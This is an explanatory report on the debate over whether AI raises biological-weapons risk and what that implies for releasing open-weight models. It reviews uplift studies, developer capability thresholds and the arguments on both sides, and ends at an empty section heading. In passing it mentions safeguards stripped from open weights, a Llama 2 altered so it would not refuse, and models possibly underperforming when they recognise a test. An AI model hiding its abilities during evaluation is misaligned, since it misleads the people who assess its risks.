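# Disagreement over AI-enabled biological risk and what it means for open-weight models

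## What the dispute is about

Biological weapons are viruses, bacteria, other organisms or toxins used deliberately to cause disease or death. Attacks with them are rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (early 2026), Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the number in all of history at under a couple of dozen. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Specialists worry about far larger attacks because an infectious agent can spread far from where it is released. The natural influenza pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in less than two years. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, cites that figure in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) as a precedent for a catastrophe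 ten times the size of COVID-19.

Informed people disagree about whether advanced AI makes a deliberate biological catastrophe much more likely. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, trace the question to a classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots identified pathogens that might cause a pandemic in less than an hour. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, fears that powerful models will give malicious people of ordinary talent the abilities of experts. Some biologists reply that virus design is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can already do. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineer describes that view and rejects it, along with the belief that a superhuman AI will invent a virus that ends civilisation. 80,000 Hours' *What are experts in biosecurity worried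 about?* draws on anonymous interviews with more than a dozen specialists, who are similarly divided. One thinks the time left to solve the major technical problems has collapsed, while another says of AI that "we're in the hype part of that cycle now".

### Open-weight and closed models

The disagreement matters most for the decision to publish a capable model, which nobody can reverse. An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Users of a closed model have no access to the weights and instead send requests to servers run by the developer or a licensed host, who can refuse a request, record it or close the user's account.

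People often call open-weight models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and training process, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats openness as a matter of degree with no single agreed definition. Some arrangements, such as access for vetted researchers only, fall between a public download and a fully closed service.

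Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer see what people do with it or enforce its safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and account controls), which others can remove. A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them once others have copied them. The loss of central control also has benefits, many of which Tse and colleagues list: outside researchers can check a developer's claims, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and people who speak languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies these benefits, but people disagree about how much risk comes with them.

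### Language models and biological design tools

"AI" here refers to two kinds of system, and a claim about one may not apply to the other. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer in ordinary language. They can summarise scientific literature, help plan an experiment and suggest why one went wrong. Biological design tools are specialised models, trained on biological data such as sequences or structures, that predict or design molecules or genomes. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins.

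Using a language model takes little expertise, while using a biological design tool takes a good deal. A reporter for Transformer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of the entry. The threats differ accordingly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) associates language models mainly with easier access to existing knowledge and design tools with new abilities, a distinction it credits to the researcher Sandbrink. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly treats easier access to known agents and faster development of new ones as separate threat scenarios.

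Researchers have used AI design tools to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses proved viable in the laboratory. The bioengineer in War on the Rocks says that only designs at least 92 per cent identical to an existing virus survived, so the tools recombined and varied what already existed in nature. But Chan and colleagues find no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from end to end and experimenters then validated it.

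The two families are also increasingly being combined. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running a program or searching a database. It can also operate a design tool for its user. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects biologists to work this way within a few years. If he is right, the difficulty of using design tools will offer less protection against misuse than it does now, and a general-purpose model that cannot itself design a protein may still help a user design one.

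### Uplift, marginal risk and tacit knowledge

Much of the argument concerns uplift, which writers define in different ways. Chan and colleagues mean the ability of AI to get complex research done faster and with less human expertise, while Guerra, at RAND, speaks of "bioweapons uplift" when a model lowers the technical, operational or motivational barriers to acquiring a weapon. This report uses uplift to mean how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise use, usually the internet. A model's high score on a biology exam therefore doesn't demonstrate uplift, since a good search engine might have helped the same person nearly as much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's capabilities, among its priorities for biological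 security. In these studies, researchers usually give one group of volunteers a model and another group only the internet, then set both the same harmless task.

Even a clear result of this kind can be described in more than one way. Suppose 5 in 100 volunteers finish a task with the internet alone and 10 in 100 finish it with a model. The model has doubled the success rate, but 90 in 100 still fail. Anyone who hears only one of these facts will misjudge the danger.

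Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models, tools and publications make possible. A new open-weight model might provide a great deal of uplift compared with the internet and still add almost no marginal risk, if an equally able model has been free to download for months. Because each release changes the baseline for the next, ten releases can each add a little risk and together add a lot. A judgement about marginal risk therefore depends on the date chosen as the baseline.

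Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In a laboratory it includes steady hands, the ability to notice when a culture looks wrong, and a sense of which of many possible mistakes has spoiled a result. Those who doubt the danger rely heavily on this point, because even a model trained on every textbook has no hands-on experience. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, is less sure that all such knowledge is really tacit. He suggested to Transformer that people may call some knowledge tacit only because no human can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. A language model can hold those facts, so in his view part of the barrier is a limit of human memory, and only the need for manual skill will last.

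### The path to an attack

A biological attack involves several broad stages. A person or group must want to cause mass harm and keep wanting it (intent), know what to do (knowledge), obtain what they need (materials), produce and test an agent (laboratory work), and use it in a way that harms many people (release). In an interview with RAND, Guerra calls information from a model "one small step" on that long pathway. There are technical, operational and motivational obstacles at every stage.

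Because every stage is necessary, the chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a group already has the intent and has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding at each of the three remaining stages. Its overall chance is one in a thousand. If AI made success at one stage certain, the overall chance would rise tenfold to one in a hundred, which is still low. If AI helped at all three, the gains would multiply and the overall chance could rise quickly. So two people can agree about how much a model helps with knowledge and still disagree completely about the danger, because they differ over the stages where the model helps less or not at all.

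The evidence covers some stages better than others, since most tests concern knowledge and the planning of laboratory work. Götting thinks researchers understand the operational side less well, and nobody can run a realistic trial of intent. Batalis told Transformer that, with so few attacks on record, it is hard to say whether a lack of knowledge or something else has held people back.

### Three pictures of what AI would do

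Arguments about AI and biological weapons often go wrong because the parties have different AI systems in mind. In the mildest case, a person asks an AI for advice, then decides what to do and does it themselves. Most experiments so far have tested this arrangement.

In a second picture, the AI does much more of the thinking. The person supplies the intent, the physical labor and the materials, while the system does much of the planning, design and troubleshooting. It breaks the goal into tasks, chooses tools, interprets results and proposes the next step. This report calls this "semi-autonomous biological risk." The field has no settled definition of that phrase, and papers use the similar term "partial autonomy" differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a five-level scale on which "partial autonomy" is level 2 and describes a system that can carry out a range of automated tasks.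 On the scale in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025), it is level 1 and describes a simple tool that follows a script and keeps no memory.

There is no sharp line between an AI system that advises scientists and one that works semi-autonomously. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, describes a user who had Claude draft an entire grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan, in about an hour. This is one of five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also serve a weapons programme. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. In all five cases, a person chose the project and people did any laboratory work.

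In the most dramatic scenario, an AI agent starts a weapons project itself or carries one out with no person in charge. No public evidence shows an agent doing either. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says so, though it otherwise argues for taking agents seriously. One reason is the physical work involved. Robots directed by AI have performed some routine laboratory procedures in research settings, but the bioengineer in War on the Rocks holds that any conceivable way of releasing an AI-designed virus still requires hands-on work by a trained technician, and expects automated laboratories to become more common only in the 2030s. The current dispute is therefore mostly about AI that advises a person who intends harm, or that works semi-autonomously for one.

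### Four claims that people run together

The claim that AI makes biological attacks more likely can mean at least four things: that current models are dangerous, that future models will be, that novices gain the most from them, or that experts do. A person can accept any one of these and reject the rest.

Whether current models are dangerous is a separate question from whether future ones will be. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current ones. This is a statement of uncertainty, not a finding that today's models are dangerous. The bioengineer in War on the Rocks thinks that moderately skilled people can already do more with AI tools than without them, and that the team needed to produce a new virus will keep shrinking.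 Someone who worries only about future models may accept every open release so far and still want developers to set a capability threshold in advance, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

Specialists disagree about who gains most from AI assistance, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the debate as continuing. Amodei worries largely about novices, of whom there are very many. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. States may gain least relative to what they can already do, but a modest gain could matter more in their hands because they have the staff and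 laboratories to use it. "Gains most" can therefore mean the largest relative improvement or the largest increase in the harm someone could do, and those need not fall to the same people.

Whether novices or experts gain most from AI affects which evidence and safeguards are relevant. An experiment in which beginners fail at lab work is reassuring about beginners but provides little evidence about a trained virologist using the same model. Anthropic built its models' filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. In two of its five cases, researchers redesigning toxins worked largely unhindered, and Anthropic says the filter is meant to behave this way. People who think novices gain most will find that design sensible, but those who think experts do will see a large gap in it.

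### From the laboratory to release policy

A position on open weights depends on several cruxes, which are factual questions whose answers would change a person's conclusion. The first is whether people with a model succeed at practical laboratory biology more often than people without one. If they do, the second is whether missing skill is what prevents attacks, or whether materials, organisation and the scarcity of people who want mass death would stop most attempts anyway. The third is how much of an expert's work AI can take over, now and in a few years, because a barrier that stops a novice who only gets advice from AI might not stop one who uses it for most of the intellectual work.

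Even if a model has a dangerous capability, that is a reason to withhold its weights only to the extent that releasing them would add to what closed models, earlier open models and ordinary software already provide, and only if withholding them would keep the capability from people who might misuse it. The remaining disagreement is partly about values, namely how much added risk of a rare catastrophe is worth accepting for everyday benefits, and who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is thin.

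## The case for expecting grave risk

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), argues at length that AI could bring about a biological catastrophe. Amodei returned to the subject in July 2026, in a statement on open-weight models. His argument comes down to four premises:

1. Few people have had both the skill to cause a pandemic and the wish to cause one, and AI could give the skill to people who already have the wish.
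2. A disease that spreads from person to person has no fixed limit on how many people it kills, so even a small chance of an attack carries a large expected loss.
3. An attack may be quick, while defence against it takes years.
4. AI models are improving fast, so tests of last year's models understate what next year's will be able to do.

He concludes that, across millions of people and a few years, there is "a serious risk of a major attack" that could cause millions of casualties or more. He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible.

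### Skill and motive

Amodei suspects that the ability to cause a pandemic and the desire to do so rarely occur together, and may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. He acknowledges exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But none of these attackers used a contagious agent, which he attributes to a lack of ability.

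He fears that AI will break this pattern by not only supplying facts but also coaching a "disturbed loner" through a process that takes weeks or months. The model would help whenever something went wrong, much as technical support helps someone who can't fix a computer.

The argument depends on the number of people involved. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people want to kill on a huge scale and that 10 of them could make a contagious weapon today. If AI enabled 1 in 100 of the others to make one, about 110 people could do so, eleven times as many as before. An experiment in which 99 in 100 novices fail would not rule out such an increase.

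The historical record supports the premise only weakly, since a lack of knowledge may not be what has kept attacks rare. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Ivins may have used anthrax because he preferred it or had it available, not because he lacked the ability to use a contagious agent. Amodei also addresses the finding that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against his view. He replies that if attacks are difficult, those who succeed will be capable people, whatever the link between ability and motive in the general population. That is correct, but it means that the education of known terrorists cannot confirm his view either.

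Amodei says the best objection to his argument is that bad actors may not use AI's help. The people AI would newly enable are the least likely to have the patience for months of careful work. A biological attack also might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and doesn't fit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. He adds that mass murderers tend to copy one another, so serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, with no change in technology to explain the shift.

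He thinks all this is "very flimsy protection" because motives and fashions in violence can change, and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have been willing to prepare for a long time. His reply shows that an attempt is possible, but he doesn't estimate how many people would make one, so that part of the premise rests on judgement.

### A small chance of an enormous loss

An attacker who uses a contagious disease doesn't need to reach most of the victims, because infected people spread it to others until enough people become immune or avoid one another. The expected loss from such an attack is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. If an attack that kills 10 million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 10,000 deaths a year, even though in almost every year nobody dies.

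Amodei also considers a worse possibility, mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, and scientists might one day build organisms from the mirror-image versions. There might be nothing on Earth that could break such organisms down, so they could spread uncontrollably. In a 2024 report, prominent scientists wrote that mirror bacteria could plausibly be created in one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than today's might shorten that time, but he acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the creation of mirror life and its effects.

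The multiplication is sound, but nobody knows the numbers that go into it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to calculate the expected harm from AI in two fields, cyberattacks and biological attacks, using the same formula:

Risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and H the harm if it does. For cyberattacks, they could draw on crime surveys and test results. For biology, they found that the number of sophisticated attempts is effectively zero, that nobody has observed the chance of completing every step, and that casualty numbers are hypothetical. They concluded that the evidence was too thin to set a numerical threshold. In the example above, lowering the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 cuts the expected loss from 10,000 deaths a year to 100, and no existing data could show which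 chance is closer to the truth. The size of the possible loss is a good reason to take the question seriously, but it can't replace an estimate of how likely the loss is.

### Attack and defence

In his July statement, Amodei worries that capable models might let attackers quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas defence is "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines. RAND researchers take a similar view of the general balance. Their summary, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, lists five asymmetries between attackers and defenders, four of which favour the attacker. For instance, pathogens multiply by themselves, while people have to discover, test, make and distribute a vaccine. Producing something dangerous also costs far less than protecting a population from it.

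The comparison with Warp Speed needs some care, because making and giving enough COVID-19 vaccine doses took longer than developing the first vaccines. US regulators authorised those in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Amodei also lists defences that do not require a vaccine, including protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection. Harvard's Belfer Center says outbreak detection is too reactive because health authorities often notice a threat only after it has begun to spread, but it expects wastewater and air monitoring to shorten the delay. Attackers therefore currently have an advantage, though its size depends partly on what governments choose to build. Amodei agrees that technology could one day shift the balance towards defence.

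He wants rigorous testing before release to settle whether a model helps attackers more than defenders. Such tests can measure what a model contributes to scientific work, but not how fast a country would notice an outbreak and vaccinate its people, which is the part of the comparison that takes years.

### Last year's evidence and next year's models

Amodei believes that most sceptics underrate the speed of progress. He recalls that in 2023 they said models offered nothing beyond a Google search, and later that models couldn't help with the whole process of making a weapon. By mid-2025, Anthropic's own measurements suggested to him that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. In January 2026 he thought that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no training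 in biology, through the whole process.

Results from tests of knowledge fit this account. Human experts score about 22 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. GPT-4o scored about 30 per cent, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about 52 per cent.

Results closer to a real attack have been less consistent. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised people's scores for written protocols to 1.82 times the comparison level, and Opus 4.5 raised them to 1.97 times. Anthropic had set a warning level of 2 in advance. Its next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors. The samples were small, the results had no confidence intervals, and a model may underperform if it recognises a test, so the rise and the dip may not be real. A better protocol score is also not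 the same as a higher chance of completing an attack, so these figures do not justify the phrase "likelihood of success".

Progress has continued since then, so the premise holds if it means only that old tests go out of date. It is much less certain that better knowledge carries over to the physical stages of an attack. In Anthropic's April 2026 trial of Mythos Preview, assessors found no plan that was both much improved by the model's help and likely to succeed.

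### What the conclusion cannot do without

The argument fails if something other than a lack of skill holds would-be attackers back, or if AI doesn't supply the skill they lack. If AI doesn't supply it, the rest of the argument shows only that pandemics are terrible and hard to stop, which was already true before language models existed.

The argument also depends on fast progress, because nobody has shown that an existing model can guide a novice through the whole process. If someone showed this, the argument would no longer depend on future progress.

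The argument that even a very small probability is a grave matter depends on a runaway pandemic being possible. Someone who doubts that possibility could still worry about smaller attacks, which many people would also call catastrophic. California's AI safety law, SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

Slow defence has the least effect on whether an attack happens. Faster vaccines would reduce deaths and might discourage some attackers, but they wouldn't stop others from trying. The asymmetry between attack and defence therefore does more to explain why Amodei puts prevention first than to show that an attack is likely.

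Another version of the case concerns experts rather than novices. Amodei says that AI might let people who already have expertise do even more damage than they could now. A model wouldn't have to teach a beginner laboratory skills, but the risk would depend on people with both expertise and murderous intent, who are rare.

### What developers have declared

Much depends on how much skill models already supply, so the developers' own assessments are relevant. The three companies below have each published capability thresholds for biological risk, and most of these thresholds also cover chemical weapons.

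| Developer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: the model could replace world-leading specialists in developing novel weapons from start to finish |
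| Google DeepMind | The model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | None published |

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. The company wrote in the accompanying system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, made the same point in Fortune (2025). The company used almost identical wording a few weeks later in its *GPT-5* system card.

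OpenAI applied the "High" classification and its safeguards as a precaution, after testing neither showed that the model had a dangerous ability nor ruled it out. The decision implies that the company could no longer be confident the model was safe and thought a mistake could do serious harm. People are therefore wrong to cite "High" as proof that ChatGPT can help a novice build a weapon, or to cite the lack of proof as evidence that it can't. Because OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, the rating also doesn't measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that from tools already available.

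Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025. It reported in its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help its policy guards against, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. On that basis, it later judged, provisionally and as a precaution, that Opus 4 had crossed the CB-1 threshold. In April 2026 it said it was hard to be confident whether any model passes that threshold.

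According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, and added protections aimed at both. Anthropic also said at the time that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both statements can be true because of how CB-2 is defined. An earlier version covered significant help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic had admitted that, taken literally, many models already gave such help. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company then revised the wording so that a model must be able to replace world-leading experts throughout the work. Under this revision, which Anthropic calls a clarification, a model can considerably help a skilled team and still fall below the threshold.

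Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for the later Mythos 5.1. In an outside review, MCNAIR wrote that the evidence depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The CB-2 conclusion helps show whether a model can replace top experts, but not how much it speeds them up.

### What the company heads asked for

Scientists, national security specialists and technology executives published a joint letter about synthetic DNA on 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories include Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter, published the full text as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

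The signatories ask US legislators to make synthesis screening compulsory. Companies that sell synthetic DNA or make the machines that produce it would have to screen requests for dangerous sequences and verify that customers are legitimate before shipping. Providers would also keep records of orders so investigators could trace a threat to its source. The signatories want Congress to act in its current session and suggest that states consider their own rules, based on existing federal and industry guidelines. They do not ask for any limit on AI models, open or closed.

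The letter is weaker evidence of alarm about AI than its list of names might suggest. Its signatories call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed", though they find the trend "hard to dispute" and see a real possibility that knowledge barriers will erode. They also say the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, cited AI's growing abilities as one reason she signed. But the signatories also include Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, and Aviya Skowron, head of policy at EleutherAI, a group known for releasing open models. People can sign because they fear what AI will do, or because they think it is better to stop an attack at the DNA order than at the model.

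## The case for doubting it

People who doubt that AI will lead to biological catastrophe have different reasons. Some hold that lack of information was never the main obstacle to building a biological weapon. Others say that the published evidence is weak, or that policy papers have cited one another instead of data. Many working scientists argue that existing controls are good enough, or that ordinary gaps in biosecurity deserve more attention than AI does. Rebutting one of these arguments may not answer the others.

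### Information was never the main obstacle

Since the 1980s, people have predicted that one new technique after another would let untrained people make biological weapons. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, describes AI as the latest of these techniques, after others such as DNA synthesis and the gene-editing method CRISPR. She argues that past weapons programmes struggled mainly because they lacked tacit knowledge and could not combine many kinds of work into a working whole, and that better access to technology did not solve either problem.

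Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the plant still took five years to produce it. The plant's staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years of testing.

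Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that people who expect AI to supply tacit knowledge define the term too narrowly, as a set of tips that someone could write down. Some skills are unconscious, so the people who have them cannot describe them to a model or anyone else. A team also knows things that no single member knows in full, and that knowledge disappears when the team breaks up. A user without training cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong.

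The usual reply is that models can now diagnose problems, not just recite facts. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Transformer. The result suggests that a model can do some of the troubleshooting that once took years of experience, but it has no bearing on unconscious skill or on what a team knows collectively. Troubleshooting by a model also doesn't help a novice who cannot spot a mistake. SecureBio and RAND researchers found in a 2025 laboratory trial that models often gave novices incorrect advice, according to a digest in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. That fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning, but it also means that some of the novices' trouble came from errors that a better model might not make.

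Her historical evidence is also limited because it comes largely from states trying to produce weapons on a military scale, and anthrax does not spread from person to person. Someone releasing a contagious agent might not need to produce it on that scale, but they would still have to complete the laboratory work.

### The published evidence is weak

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of this view. It reviews public research for evidence that language models would help people find information and plan an attack, or that biological design tools would help people create harmful agents.

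On the first, they compared four studies: the MIT classroom exercise with chatbots and three from RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Study | Participants | Compared with internet alone? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT classroom exercise (2023) | 9 to 12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND (2024) | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
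| Anthropic, Claude 3 (2024) | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

Only the exercise without a comparison group produced an alarming conclusion. Peppin and colleagues inferred that language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet. The inference is reasonable but a little too strong. Chance could easily explain a result that is not statistically significant, but in a study of 45 people it could also hide a real effect. Peppin and colleagues also write that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, yet their table marks the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

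Their claims about gaps in the research were better supported. They knew of no experiment that connected better access to information with success at any later stage of an attack. Developers had published few details of their methods. AI safety researchers and specialists in biological risk rarely cited each other's work, so AI safety researchers were neglecting decades of relevant practice.

The review found no known case in which misuse of design tools caused real-world harm. The tools needed expert users, failed in unexpected ways, and depended on biological data that is expensive to produce and often proprietary. Peppin and colleagues therefore expected progress to be slower and less predictable than in other areas of AI. They recommended studying the whole path to an attack and paying more attention to models built for biology than to general-purpose ones.

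The review is more cautious than people sometimes suggest. It describes biological harm from AI as a future risk and says that dismissing the possibility "would be irresponsible". Some of its authors had an interest in the answer because they worked at Cohere and Mistral AI, which publish open-weight models. Anthropic's staff also have an interest, on the other side.

Another co-author was Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. He and Arvind Narayanan, his co-author on *AI Snake Oil*, also helped write a 2024 paper on the societal impact of open models, which the review cites on marginal risk. Kapoor signed the June 2026 letter about synthetic DNA, which is consistent with the review because the letter calls the present evidence mixed but takes the trend seriously. Narayanan did not co-write the review, so it can't be taken as his opinion.

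The most common reply is that the review was out of date within months. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Peppin and colleagues relied on OpenAI's 2024 study, and that by April 2025 OpenAI had concluded its models were approaching its "High" level. This is a fair objection to using the review to judge present-day models. It doesn't answer the complaint about evidence, because OpenAI made its later "High" classification as a precaution, without definitive proof. Outsiders also can't check a developer's change of mind the way they can check an experiment.

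Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues instead for putting layered defences in place before the danger becomes undeniable or, worse, someone demonstrates it. Her argument is about what governments should do while the evidence is weak, rather than how strong the evidence is. This shift is legitimate, since proof might come only from a catastrophe itself. But her argument supports light precautions more readily than burdensome ones, and by itself it doesn't establish which kind a limit on open weights would be.

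### Citations in place of data

A year before the review, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) made a sharper accusation in *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn was looking for evidence on whether a model offers information that people could not easily get elsewhere, and whether lacking that information is what stops them from making a weapon.

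The citations fell into three groups:

- Background works on other subjects, such as AI agents for chemistry. In one of these, human experts had built 17 specialised tools for the model to use, which made it hard to say what the model itself contributed.
- Statements by OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic reported that experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and judged that the models' effect was probably small but growing fast. It did not publish the data behind this judgement.
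- Two works that looked more like science. One was an essay that called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for careful experiments. The other was the MIT classroom exercise.

Much of the rest relied on the classroom exercise. The policy paper cited it twice, and the essay, a report from the Center for AI Safety and a statement from a biosecurity meeting each cited it too. But the exercise had no comparison group of students using only a search engine, so it could not show whether chatbots made anything easier.

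1a3orn then examined a new study from some of the same researchers, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023). The researchers asked people with some training in biology to pose as attackers and find out how to get the virus behind a past pandemic. Participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, one of them altered so that it would not refuse. They found some of the necessary information but not all of it, while the researchers had already assembled the complete set from public sources. The study again had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it did not establish what Llama 2 added. It also tested only a model that was current at the time, not the future models mentioned in its title.

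In the comments, a co-author of the Llama study agreed that a search-engine group would have made it much more rigorous, and said the team had considered one and decided against it. The co-author also agreed that the study did not show that open models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by the claim about future models, describing them as cheap experts that can tutor a beginner. The co-author asked whether sceptics would bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons research should be different.

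This reply concedes 1a3orn's main point and makes a forecast instead. The forecast has held up fairly well, but it would have been just as plausible without the experiment. 1a3orn also argued that a model's value as a tutor is a weak reason to restrict open models in particular, because most questions that arise in a laboratory are harmless in themselves and a closed model will answer them too.

A commenter who worked at SecureBio offered another defence, that specialists hold evidence that would be dangerous to publish. This could explain why the public case looked thin, but it cannot strengthen that case for anyone outside the field. The commenter also acknowledged that people who misread secret evidence are still wrong. 1a3orn thought that organisations asking for laws on the basis of secret evidence should pay informed critics to work with them.

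A co-author of the policy paper called the criticism of its biological sources valid. Other readers countered that the paper had not called existing models too risky and had only asked developers to withhold a model if its risks outweighed its benefits. 1a3orn agreed that the distinction between current and future models deserved more attention, but noted that the paper also advised readers to assume the next generation might pose extreme risks.

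The weakest part of the essay is about motive. 1a3orn observed that one charitable funder, Open Philanthropy, had paid for much of this work, and suggested that it might have got the conclusions it wanted. A commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also supported the institute behind a paper that 1a3orn cited on the sceptical side. Shared funding is a reason to check the work carefully, but 1a3orn's case against the experiments is just as strong without the argument about motive.

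### Claims that have gone out of date

Some of what sceptics wrote in 2023 and 2024 was about the models available then. In January 2024 a US government commission on biotechnology concluded that "at this time" language models offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet. Later test scores and Anthropic's protocol trials make that conclusion hard to defend for knowledge and written planning. OpenAI said in 2024 that its o1 models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the models could not replace hands-on skill. It no longer gives that assurance about its newest models, although nobody has publicly shown that the 2024 claim was wrong.

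The review's doubts about design tools are also dated. The US National Academies judged in March 2025 that current or near-term AI tools could design biomolecules, including toxins, according to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*. The bioengineer in War on the Rocks reports that a growing share of AI-designed proteins work when researchers make them. Both findings concern molecules, which are far simpler than a new virus.

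1a3orn's complaint that no useful experiment existed is also out of date, because researchers have since run trials with proper comparison groups. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the model gave novices no significant help.

Other arguments apply however capable the model is. A study of uplift needs a comparison group, and outsiders cannot assess data they are not allowed to see. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Batalis works, also notes that an AI-generated design is a prediction on a computer and does no physical harm until someone makes it.

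### Controls that suffice and gaps that matter more

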